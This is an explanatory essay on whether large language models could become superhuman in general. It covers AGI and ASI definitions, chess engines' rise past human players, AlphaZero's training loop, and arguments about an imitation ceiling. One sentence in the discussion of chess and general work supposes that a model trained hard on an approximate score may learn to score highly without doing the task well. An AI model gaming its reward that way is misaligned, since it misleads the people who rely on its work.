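# Whether large language models could become superhuman in general capability, and why this remains open

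## What it would mean for a language model to be superhuman in general

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its many competitors, are neural networks that learn to predict text. People use them to draft letters, write software, check contracts and prove theorems, often with the same model for all of these tasks. Older machines such as pocket calculators and chess engines outperform everyone, but only at one kind of task. The breadth of language models raises the question of whether a successor could outperform everyone at nearly everything people do with their minds.

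Language models can now reach results that had eluded people. In May 2026 an internal model at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and a group of nine mathematicians verified the argument. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists it in a series of results from the same year. The series extends to November, when the mathematician L. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Whether language models could become superhuman in general remains open, and the answer also depends on what counts as a language model, whom it is compared with, and what "could" means.

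### From text predictor to working system

Training starts with an enormous amount of text, most of it human writing from the internet. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("un", "believ", "able"). The model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The function contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights.

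In pretraining, the first stage, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The usual penalty for one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The average penalty over the text is the cross-entropy, which *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes as the standard objective. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts published in February 2026. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but is not yet a good assistant.

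Further training then changes the same weights. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score, and the training program alters the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences between answers, or from a program if the task is checkable, such as a formal proof or a piece of code with tests. Lin points out that these later stages rewrite the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than just adding a layer of manners on top. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a long report from Google DeepMind, note that over the past year the later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computation they use. "A machine that predicts human text" is still an accurate description of where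 these models begin, but it describes the finished models less accurately each year.

After training, the weights stay fixed. To produce an answer, a program picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model again, and repeats. Using more computation at this stage, known as test-time compute, often improves the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that responded immediately answered "a sugar cube", while one that wrote out its reasoning tried a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean. The extra computation can instead go toward many separate attempts, from which a program or a person keeps the best.

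A language model only outputs text, so it needs surrounding software to do anything else. When the model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as for a literature search, the software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. This software is called a harness, and Liu gives the popular definition of an agent as "agent = model + harness". Agents can also work in teams. In Rethlas, one of the systems Liu and collaborators built for mathematics, one agent writes a candidate proof and another referees it without seeing the reasoning behind it. They repeat this process until the referee reports no critical errors or gaps. A larger system, Danus, imitates a research group, with many agents drawing on a shared store of verified facts.

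"Language model" can mean the predictor alone or the predictor with tools, reasoning time and any collaborators, and the answer to the question can depend on which is meant. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin notes that the system had changed but the predictor had not. Liu reports something similar at the research frontier. GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, produced a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 inside the Rethlas system produced a correct one in 44 minutes. These cases were selected by someone who helped build the systems. Liu also uses "model alone" to mean the model's web interface at its strongest setting, and such interfaces include search and code execution, so the comparison is between a general-purpose harness and a specialised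 one.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring the whole system rather than the bare model, because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate cleanly. They concede the awkward result that a model then gains "intelligence" from its harness, much as if a person became cleverer when handed a calculator. This hardly matters for the question of who does the world's intellectual work, since the whole system would be doing it, but it matters a good deal for explaining what the system can do. A theorem about what the bare model cannot compute may not apply once the model can write notes to itself and run programs.

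### Better than whom, and at what

The most widely used scale comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a typical person across most intellectual tasks. The scale grades a system's performance in steps and separately classifies the system as narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples |
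|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Google Assistant, IBM's Watson |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess machine Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo |
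| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | The chess engine Stockfish, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold |

The calculator is not among these because it is at Level 0, "no AI". The standard for the top level is strict, and Deep Blue, which won a match against the world chess champion, still ranks below Stockfish. Morris and colleagues call a *general* system at Level 5 artificial superintelligence, or ASI. In their last revision, of June 2024, they marked every general level from Competent upwards as not yet achieved. Genewein and colleagues, writing later, still describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

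That table compares systems with skilled adults, so the comparison at translation is with people who can translate rather than with everybody. Burnell and colleagues instead divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to test systems against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could then reach the 99th percentile on all ten and still be much worse at mathematics than a professional mathematician, because far fewer than one adult in a hundred is a professional mathematician. They acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

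The list of tasks is harder to settle than the list of people. Morris and colleagues include only cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work such as plumbing, and they stress the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. They don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass. They think it should be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people's abilities are also uneven and nobody denies that people have general intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too coarse, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, records their objection and sets the two schemes side by side.

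Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that humans are general. They prefer to aim for a system that can *learn* to exceed humans at anything important that people do. A machine that knows no law today may still qualify if it can master law when someone needs it to. The choice of definition matters most for systems that are far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Such a system may meet a definition that requires exceeding people at "most tasks" but fail one that requires "virtually all".

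Some definitions also consider speed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on AI policy, treats generality, quality and speed as separate ways a system may outperform people. Its baseline picture of superintelligence is many systems, each more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, because a program that fixes a bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. None of these definitions includes cost. A system that wrote better legal briefs than any lawyer, but at a million dollars a brief, would be superhuman at the task and still replace few lawyers.

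People also use tools, and those tools improve. Burnell and colleagues want human test-takers to have whatever tools the AI system has. Morris and colleagues leave open whether they should, but note that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace. If people's tools include AI, though, the human baseline starts to include the technology being tested.

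Genewein and colleagues try to deal with this by limiting the human side of the comparison to past technology. They define AGI as a system at median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Specifically, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should be at least ten times faster. They specify a date because people with unlimited time and technology could always build an ASI and have it do the task. They do not insist on the exact threshold. Drawing on Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, they treat intelligence as a continuum on which AGI and ASI are two well-separated regions.

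They also consider a test they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to the result. They reject it, partly because it could set the bar much higher. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because whether people still add anything depends heavily on how they and the system work together. Lin describes two medical trials that show this. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to the model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points above doctors with conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points above the conventional group, so adding doctors seemed to make the result worse. A later trial used the same cases, but the doctor and the model assessed each case independently before the model combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82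 and 85%, against 75% with conventional resources.

### One system, two verdicts

Imagine a system that can do any intellectual job a single person could do, however long, better than the best living specialist and at a specialist's pace. But assigning extra copies of the system to the same job contributes nothing.

On the scale of Morris and colleagues, this is a Level 5 general system, an ASI, because it outperforms 100% of humans in field after field. It would not meet the bar of Genewein and colleagues if the task were to design a new airliner. Ten thousand experts, the low end of "tens of thousands", put in 100,000 person-years over ten years. The system must be ten times faster, so it has one year. In that time it does one year of superb engineering and does not finish the design. By this definition it is more than AGI but clearly less than ASI.

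Without the odd limitation, suppose 100,000 copies could divide the work as well as a good engineering firm does. In one year they would put in the same 100,000 person-years, all at better than expert quality, and the verdict would be reversed. No single copy would be any smarter, since only the hardware and the software that coordinates the copies would differ. Genewein and colleagues make a bolder version of the argument, in which the individual systems are only at human level. They think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, count as ASI. This depends on the copies coordinating well, and they list the growing burden of orchestration in large groups among the things that could prevent it.

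### Three readings of "could"

The claim that a language model could become superhuman in general may mean only that such a machine is possible in principle. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, especially if collectives of AI systems count. Their reasons are mostly about hardware, because a program can run faster on a faster computer and its owner can copy it exactly, including its memories. Neither is possible with a brain. Someone could accept these reasons without believing that anyone knows how to build the machine.

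A stronger claim is that present methods lead there. The same report describes a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe of pretraining, further training, test-time compute and tools is insufficient even for human-level AGI, though it cites no poll. The missing ingredients it names include much longer working memory, learning that continues after training, and robust decisions in interactive settings. Elsewhere it finds some theoretical grounds, which it calls neither complete nor conclusive, for thinking that the current approach could reach ASI without hitting a fundamental obstacle. The two passages are consistent because Genewein and colleagues count the missing ingredients as evolutions of the present recipe, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture. A sceptic who says language models will never get there may therefore expect the same kind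 of system as an engineer who says they will once they can keep learning.

The remaining reading concerns dates, which also depend on money, chips, electricity and the pace of research. If a superhuman general system is likely by 2035, it must be possible in principle, but it may come from a method nobody has thought of yet. Present methods might also be sufficient, but at a price nobody will pay for the next fifty years. A theorem about what a network of fixed size can compute is relevant only to what is possible for that network without its tools. Rising test scores are relevant to dates, and they neither support nor refute the theorem.

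## How chess engines passed the best human players

Chess is the clearest case of machines going from beginner's play to far beyond the world champion at something people had long treated as a test of intellect. It is also unusually well documented, because chess players have numerical ratings. A player's Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rises with wins and falls with losses, and it changes more after a surprising result. A beginner is rated about 800 and an average player about 1500. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, in May 2014.

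### From the first programs to the champions' defeat

In 1956 MANIAC, a computer at Los Alamos, beat a novice at a simplified form of chess. The Bernstein program, the first to play the complete game, followed in about 1957 and seems to have played like a beginner. Ten years later Mac Hack VI, a program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, examined ten positions a second. It beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had claimed that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. By the end of 1968 it had a rating of 1529, close to the average for American tournament players.

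Computers took much longer to beat stronger players. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and in 1978 he won the bet by defeating the best program of the day 3½–1½. In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. But Deep Thought, which began as a university project, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in 1988, and the next year it beat Levy 4–0. Kasparov, by then world champion, still won both his games against it.

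IBM developed Deep Thought into Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chips designed only for chess. Kasparov beat it 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. That was the first match a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions, but six games are weak evidence about which side was stronger. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) explained in 1995 that two equally strong programs might finish one forty-game match 28–12 and the next 12–28.

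The association's members had been testing ordinary chess programs at home, at tournament speed, since 1984. One member had contributed 5,770 games by the end of 1994. The top programs on their list show how strong a chess program people could buy and run without a supercomputer.

| Year-end | Leading program | Processor | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502, 4 MHz | 1631 |
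| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz | 2138 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | Pentium, 200 MHz | 2418 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2709 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2902 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3238 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3366 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 1800X, 3.6 GHz | 3573 |

Results against human players agree fairly well with the list. In 2002 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, a program running on commercially available hardware, and in 2003 Kasparov drew 2–2 with a version of the same program. Kramnik lost a match to a desktop program in 2006, and nobody has staged a major match like it since. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw.

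### Forty-nine years in the human range

Machines took about 49 years to go from the bottom of the human range in chess to the top, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a study by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI progress. Katja Grace, the study's main author, set the bottom of the range at a rating of 800 and the top at the highest human rating, then looked for the year in which machines reached each.

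The starting date is less well supported than the end date. It comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave a machine a rating of about 800 in 1957 without citing a source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. Grace chose the later date partly to avoid exaggerating the width of the human range. For the end date, she chose 2006, when Rybka's rating of 2902 exceeded Kasparov's best of 2851. She didn't use Deep Blue's victory because winning a match doesn't establish a higher rating.

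According to the study's summary, engines then took about 11 more years to reach the best play of 2020. The body of the study gives at least 14 years, which matches the dates 2006 and 2020. The 11-year figure may count only to 2017, when a new kind of program called AlphaZero appeared. Neither figure marks an end to progress, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound to chess performance.

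An error of a few years in the starting date would make little difference. Even counting from 1968, when Mac Hack VI was already an average tournament player, programs took another 38 years to pass the best human. This fits poorly with a well-known argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so a machine that reached an ordinary person's level might pass Einstein's almost at once. In chess, crossing the gap between ordinary and outstanding people took most of the history of computing.

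AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists companion studies of Go, English draughts and StarCraft, games whose main public milestones allow a rough comparison. The first draughts programs date from the early 1950s. The program Chinook won a world title in 1994, and by 2007 its makers had proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Go programs appeared in the 1960s and improved gradually for decades, until AlphaGo made a large, rapid jump and beat the leading professionals in 2016 and 2017. StarCraft, a video game of war and economy, came out in 1998. In 2019 the program AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players at the game's sequel, which is very strong but not superhuman. So programs took roughly four or five decades to reach the top human level in each board game.

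### What the present gap means

The Elo system converts a difference in ratings into an expected score. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating *R_A* and player B has rating *R_B*, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the formula, players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Carlsen first in the world in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura each 12 points behind. Either of them should therefore score about 0.48 per game against him.

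For a current engine, take Stockfish 17.1, which had a rating of 3792 on the fast-chess list that CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, computed on 16 May. The difference from Carlsen is 988 points. Dividing by 400 gives 2.47, and 10^2.47 is about 295, so

E = 1 / (1 + 295) ≈ 0.0034

Carlsen would expect one point from about 296 games. If he never won, that would be one draw in every 148.

This calculation compares ratings from two separate pools, which the formula does not justify. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine on a list would not change any prediction about games between those engines. Games among engines therefore can't show how their ratings compare with human ratings. The CCRL figure comes from nearly two million games between programs, at two minutes per player plus a second per move, while Carlsen earned his rating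 in slow games against humans.

SSDF tried to link the computer and human rating pools through several hundred serious tournament games between the two. It repeatedly had to lower its ratings, by 49 points in 1985, a further 23, and about 20 more in 1986, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. As programs improved, suitable human opponents became harder to find. SSDF also considered matches between players more than 400 points apart meaningless because the results carry too little statistical information, and the gap between the top engines and Carlsen is now more than twice that.

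The estimate depends noticeably on the choice of rating list. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports the association's first rating above 3600, a provisional 3610 for the engine Lc0 after 297 games. Against an engine with that rating, Carlsen would expect to score one point in about 105 games, nearly three times as often as in the Stockfish example. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with altered starting positions. Nobody doubts that the engines are far ahead of people, but it is unknown whether they are 800 or 1,000 points ahead on a human scale, and almost nobody has a reason to play the hundreds of games needed to find out.

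### Where the strength came from

A traditional engine searches by generating the legal moves from the current position, then the replies to each, and so on, until it has a large tree. It scores each position at the ends of the tree, for example by counting pieces and checking the safety of the kings. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best option. A move that wins a queen gets a poor score if the opponent can give checkmate two moves later, provided the search goes that deep.

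Faster hardware lets the same program look further ahead. SSDF estimated that doubling the processor's speed was worth about 70 rating points, both in the mid-1980s and in 1995. Mac Hack VI examined ten positions a second, while Stockfish 8 on a desktop processor from around 2020 examines about 71 million.

Better software also contributed. From 2001 to 2007, the leaders of the Swedish list all ran on the same model of processor, an Athlon at 1200 MHz, while the top rating rose from 2709 to 2935. The programs passed the best human rating in that period, so the gain that took them past it came from better software.

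*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) measures how a modern engine weakens as it gets less computation. The experiment matched Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, against itself with half the thinking time, and repeated the halving twelve times. The engine started with a rating of 3302 at 17.5 million positions per move. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 points and the last by 335. Its rating was still 2977 with 1/128 of the original computation and 2802 with 1/256, so Kasparov's level lies between those two.

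The author then matched these speeds to old processors, with errors of up to a factor of a few. Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from about 1997, whereas the programs people had at home did not reach it until about 2006. On this estimate, suitable hardware was available to anyone for roughly ten years before home programs were good enough to play at that level on it.

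Chess engines surpassed the best human players before they adopted neural networks. Deep Rybka 3 was rated more than 350 points above any human in 2008, and Stockfish first used a neural network to score positions in version 12, in 2020. Learned evaluation widened the lead that engines already had. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay on AI progress, reverses this order. It credits the combination of neural networks and classic programming with making Stockfish stronger than both Carlsen and Deep Blue, and says that engines began to beat people handily once they had some learned judgement.

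The most complete use of learning is AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in December 2017. The programmers gave it the rules of chess and no human games. It has one neural network, which takes a position and produces two things: a probability *p* for each legal move, and a value *v*, its estimate of the final result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training repeats three steps:

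1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches, using the network's probabilities to decide which lines to explore and its values to judge them. The search produces revised move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess.
2. The game ends with a result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1.
3. The training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part makes the value agree better with the result. The second makes the network's first guess more like the outcome of the search.

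The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. Language model pretraining uses the same −log *p* penalty, but its target is the next word of a human text, whereas AlphaZero's is what its own search preferred, so the quality of human play does not limit it. AlphaZero reached a rating just below 3500, according to AI Impacts' reading of a small and poorly labelled graph from its creators. Lc0, the engine that broke 3600 on the Swedish list, is an open-source project that follows the same method.

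### Teams of people and engines

Human advice remained useful for a time after engines became superhuman. Early engines had known weaknesses, and Kramnik won two games in his 2002 match by playing quietly for long-term advantages that lay beyond the program's search. A person who understood such weaknesses could also help an engine avoid them. In June 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in the first "advanced chess" event, in which each player consulted an engine but made the final decision on each move.

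Starting in 2005, a series of online tournaments let any combination of people and programs compete. ZackS, an amateur team skilled at handling chess software, won the first tournament against competitors that included grandmasters using their own engines. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage in adding a human to an engine. In 2017 an engine entered under the name Zor won a large tournament of this type, and the best human-engine team came third. Kasparov said that year that a team with a good operator could still beat the top engines.

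On this evidence, teams of humans and engines kept an edge over engines alone for roughly seven to eleven years after 2006. The end date is uncertain because it rests on a few tournaments with different entrants and hardware, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. Still, it is clear enough that engines first surpassed every human player and seemed to stop benefiting from human help only about a decade later.

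### From chess engines to language models

Chess programs were weak at first, then respectable, then better than every human player. People who judged them by their faults at the time misjudged how good they would become. The successors of ChatGPT might follow the same course across intellectual work in general.

*The descendants of ChatGPT will eventually be smarter than us*, an early blog post about ChatGPT's successors, responded to commentators who were unimpressed by ChatGPT. It contrasted chess programs, which only play a game, with ChatGPT, which could write at high-school level on almost any subject. It predicted college-level and then PhD-level text within a few more years. *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, a set of notes, argues that there is reason to expect more, because large neural networks readily become superhuman at what developers explicitly train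 them for, and language models already predict text better than people do. It suggests that they lag at jokes or mathematical reasoning because pretraining rewards those skills only indirectly.

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* makes the comparison with chess directly, but focuses on what happens to people afterwards. More people play chess than ever, and they play it better. Stafford cites an analysis of 125 years of professional games in which the share of moves matching Stockfish's choice rises faster among players born after about 1980, who could learn from strong programs when young. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* comes closest to the claim about capability, with a section headed "More Problems are Starting to Look Like Chess".

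The history supports one part of the analogy well. If human ability were a natural barrier, progress should have slowed as programs approached it. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by about 49 points a year in the six years before 2006 and by about 48 a year in the fourteen years after. The second figure includes a jump of 303 points in 2008, when the testers moved to new hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* suggests that this jump is peculiar to the Swedish list. From 2008 to 2020 the rating rose by only about 28 points a year, but by then the engines were already hundreds of points above the human champion.

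Some people wrongly predicted that computers would never master chess, and others wrongly predicted that they would do so soon. Dreyfus lost to a program, and in 1978 the veteran master Edward Lasker conceded in print, "My contention that computers cannot play like a master, I retract." Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and they were wrong by about three decades. Levy, who predicted only that no program would beat him by 1978, was right. Consistent with this record, Carlini argues in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that within five years the best language models might exceed human experts or might improve only in ordinary ways, and that denying either possibility would be a mistake.

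Chess is a selected example, since people cite it because the machines won. Self-driving cars spent years somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best, and someone who had picked driving as the model for all of AI would have formed a different view of how quickly machines pass the best humans.

The larger difficulty is that most work is not much like chess. The rules of chess are fixed and complete, so a program can simulate the game perfectly. Formal mathematics is similar, and programming partly so, but legislatures change the laws a lawyer works with, and a client may change the goal halfway through. Every chess game also ends in an undisputed result. A computer can check a formal proof just as conclusively, but people may still disagree about whether a business plan was good after the business has closed.

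Another difference is that a chess program can practice by playing millions of games against itself, because a simulated game is a real game. If someone ran AlphaZero's loop on housing policy, a network could propose policies and a search could compare them, but the loop would have almost nothing to learn from. The result *z* would arrive once, perhaps ten years later, and would also reflect interest rates, migration and everything else that had affected the housing market.

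General work also lacks a rating scale that people and machines share. Even in chess, human and engine ratings are only loosely linked. Management and historical scholarship have no such ratings, so researchers have to construct each comparison with people separately, and two reasonable comparisons may give different results about whether a machine is ahead.

Someone who accepts the analogy can reply that people don't have these advantages either. A minister who tries a housing policy sees a single result that is hard to interpret, and learns what they can from it. To be superhuman, a machine only has to do better than that, perhaps by combining the experience of thousands of copies at work. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could make up for a shortage of good training data by learning from their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. Engines also passed the champions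 in 2006 without AlphaZero's self-play loop, so it can't have been necessary for passing people, even at chess.

The best sceptical reply is that Rybka still depended on exact rules. Its search could follow a line of play ten moves deep and always end at a position the game could really reach. A ten-step plan for a company has no such guarantee, and errors in the imagined steps accumulate. Where there is no certain result to learn from, developers must use an approximate score, such as a human rating or another model's rating, and a system trained hard enough on such a score may learn to get high scores without doing the task well. Stockfish's skill is also useless outside chess. If each kind of work needed its own rules, scores and decades of effort, repeating the success in chess many times would still not produce general capability.

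Unlike a chess engine, a single language model already does many kinds of work. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the skill a model gains on tasks that a program can check, where training most resembles chess, carries over to tasks that no program can check. The history of chess engines provides no evidence on this, because nobody used the engines for anything but chess.

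## Arguments from how language models learn and run

The imitation ceiling is the claim that a system trained to continue what people write would end up no more capable than they are. This seems natural for language models because, unlike AlphaZero, they begin by learning from people.

### The imitation ceiling at its strongest

The argument is strongest when it doesn't depend on flaws in today's models. Suppose developers have unlimited text, a network of any size and a training method that never gets stuck.

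1. Pretraining rewards a model only for the probabilities it gives to the next token of human text.
2. The average penalty is lowest when those probabilities match how often people really write each continuation.
3. A model with matching probabilities writes text that nobody can distinguish from human text.
4. Human text contains only what humans are able to think of.
5. Therefore even a perfectly trained model writes nothing beyond human ability.

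Because of the second step, pretraining can make a model less accurate. Suppose 70% of the people who write about some question answer it correctly and the other 30% all make the same mistake. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and the mistaken one 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average penalty of 1.39. Pretraining would therefore push the second model towards giving the wrong answer 30% of the time.

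Users can avoid this by taking the model's most likely answer instead of drawing one at random. The model with matching probabilities is then always right on this question, which is better than its average source. Taking the most likely answer works like a majority vote among the writers. Researchers have proved when such a vote beats every contributor, and have tested the idea on chess. But a vote doesn't help with a question that most writers get wrong.

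The argument also applies only to a base model. Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score instead of to predict human text, and that score can keep rising past the human level. The limits of pretraining still matter, because the later stages start from the pretrained model.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what a person writes can take more intelligence than the person has. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, such as "2773, 47, 59". The writer only had to multiply 47 by 59, but a model that reads from left to right gets 2773 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. With primes of several hundred digits, the multiplication is still trivial, but no publicly known method can factor the product in a reasonable time.

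Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce, though to a lesser degree. An author may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. People also make mistakes, and predicting exactly which ones takes knowledge of both the subject and the person. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays you perfectly, errors included, without being as error-prone as you are.

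However, a model that predicts human text well also reproduces human mistakes. Even if pretraining did produce a superhuman predictor, its text might stay at the human level until a different prompt or further training drew out the rest of its ability. The argument that learning from human text limits a model to human ability therefore holds for what the model writes, but not for what it must be able to work out.

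Yudkowsky's examples show that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not that training produces it. A commenter who defended the essay agreed that knowing the lowest possible penalty tells us little about the penalty a particular system will reach. Another noted that practically any task, including computing digits of pi, leaves room for improvement above the human level. Yudkowsky concedes that a GPT model obviously won't learn to factor large numbers through pretraining. Lists of factored numbers are also rare, so a model that learned to factor them would hardly reduce its average penalty.

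Genewein and colleagues take the same idea to its theoretical limit, Solomonoff induction. This idealised method of prediction considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Averaged over all computable environments, no other method makes fewer mistakes. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as an approximation to this ideal with limited resources, and suggest that adding a planning component could in theory turn such a predictor into a general agent. But no computer can run the ideal method, and brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains. The theory therefore doesn't establish that a real network comes close to what perfect training would produce.

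### Text that records more than people know

Step 4 of the argument is false. A researcher types the results section of a paper, but the experiment determines the numbers, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. A file of games between chess engines contains moves that no human would have found. To predict that file perfectly, a model would have to play as well as the engines, and in this case the moves it wrote would show that strength.

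The wording of the prompt could then matter a lot. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, including the mistakes an astronomer would make. If the user instead gives it the first words of an observation from that date, the model should predict the observation itself, and may do so better than any astronomer.

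Pretraining again rewards the superhuman ability, but one experiment suggests that this may not be enough for a model to learn it. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes work by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues. They gave a model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravitation. The model produced a different incorrect law for each system. A larger model might still have found Newton's law.

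Older statistical work is more encouraging, though it concerns much simpler problems. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which regression formulas using only a few cues outperformed experts at clinical judgements. But he knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people by extrapolating better from the same data.

### Combining many specialists

A language model learns from many writers, and Cunningham uses an example with two to show how it can outperform both. In his formal model, the answer to each question comes from adding some hidden quantities and subtracting others. In this example the quantities are *a*, *b* and *c*, and their true values are 5, 2 and 1.

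Ann has observed that *a* + *b* + *c* = 8 and *a* − *b* + *c* = 4. She can work out that *b* = 2 and *a* + *c* = 6, but not the values of *a* and *c*. Ben has observed that *a* + *b* + *c* = 8 and *a* + *b* − *c* = 6. He can work out that *c* = 1 and *a* + *b* = 7, but not the values of *a* and *b*. If both are asked for *a* − *b* − *c* and assume their two unknown quantities are equal, Ann answers −2 and Ben answers −1. A model trained on what they both wrote down can solve for all three quantities and give the right answer, 2.

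This works because Ann and Ben wrote only about what they had seen. Cunningham conjectures that if they also wrote down guesses about everything else, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and put a − b + c at 2.5, although Ann knows that it is 4. He infers that language models work so well because people tend to write about what they know. On subjects where the most talkative people know the least, such as conspiracy theories, an imitator could be worse than the average person. An imitator also does worse, on average, than an expert who leaves some observations unwritten. If it learns from a single author who writes everything down, it only matches that author.

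Cunningham distinguishes several standards for "superhuman". A model could qualify by making smaller errors than the average person, the average of everyone's answers, or the best single person. The hardest standard requires it to beat whoever is best at each question. Consistency and wide expertise can be enough for the easier standards, but the hardest requires the kind of inference that neither Ann nor Ben could make, better extrapolation, or the use of people's tacit knowledge.

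Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't state. Many people can recognise a good summary or an attractive picture that they couldn't have produced. Developers can use this knowledge by training a model on people's judgements of its work. In one experiment that Cunningham cites, people preferred summaries from a model trained this way to human-written ones 70% of the time. He warns that the human writers may not have been trying to write what the judges wanted.

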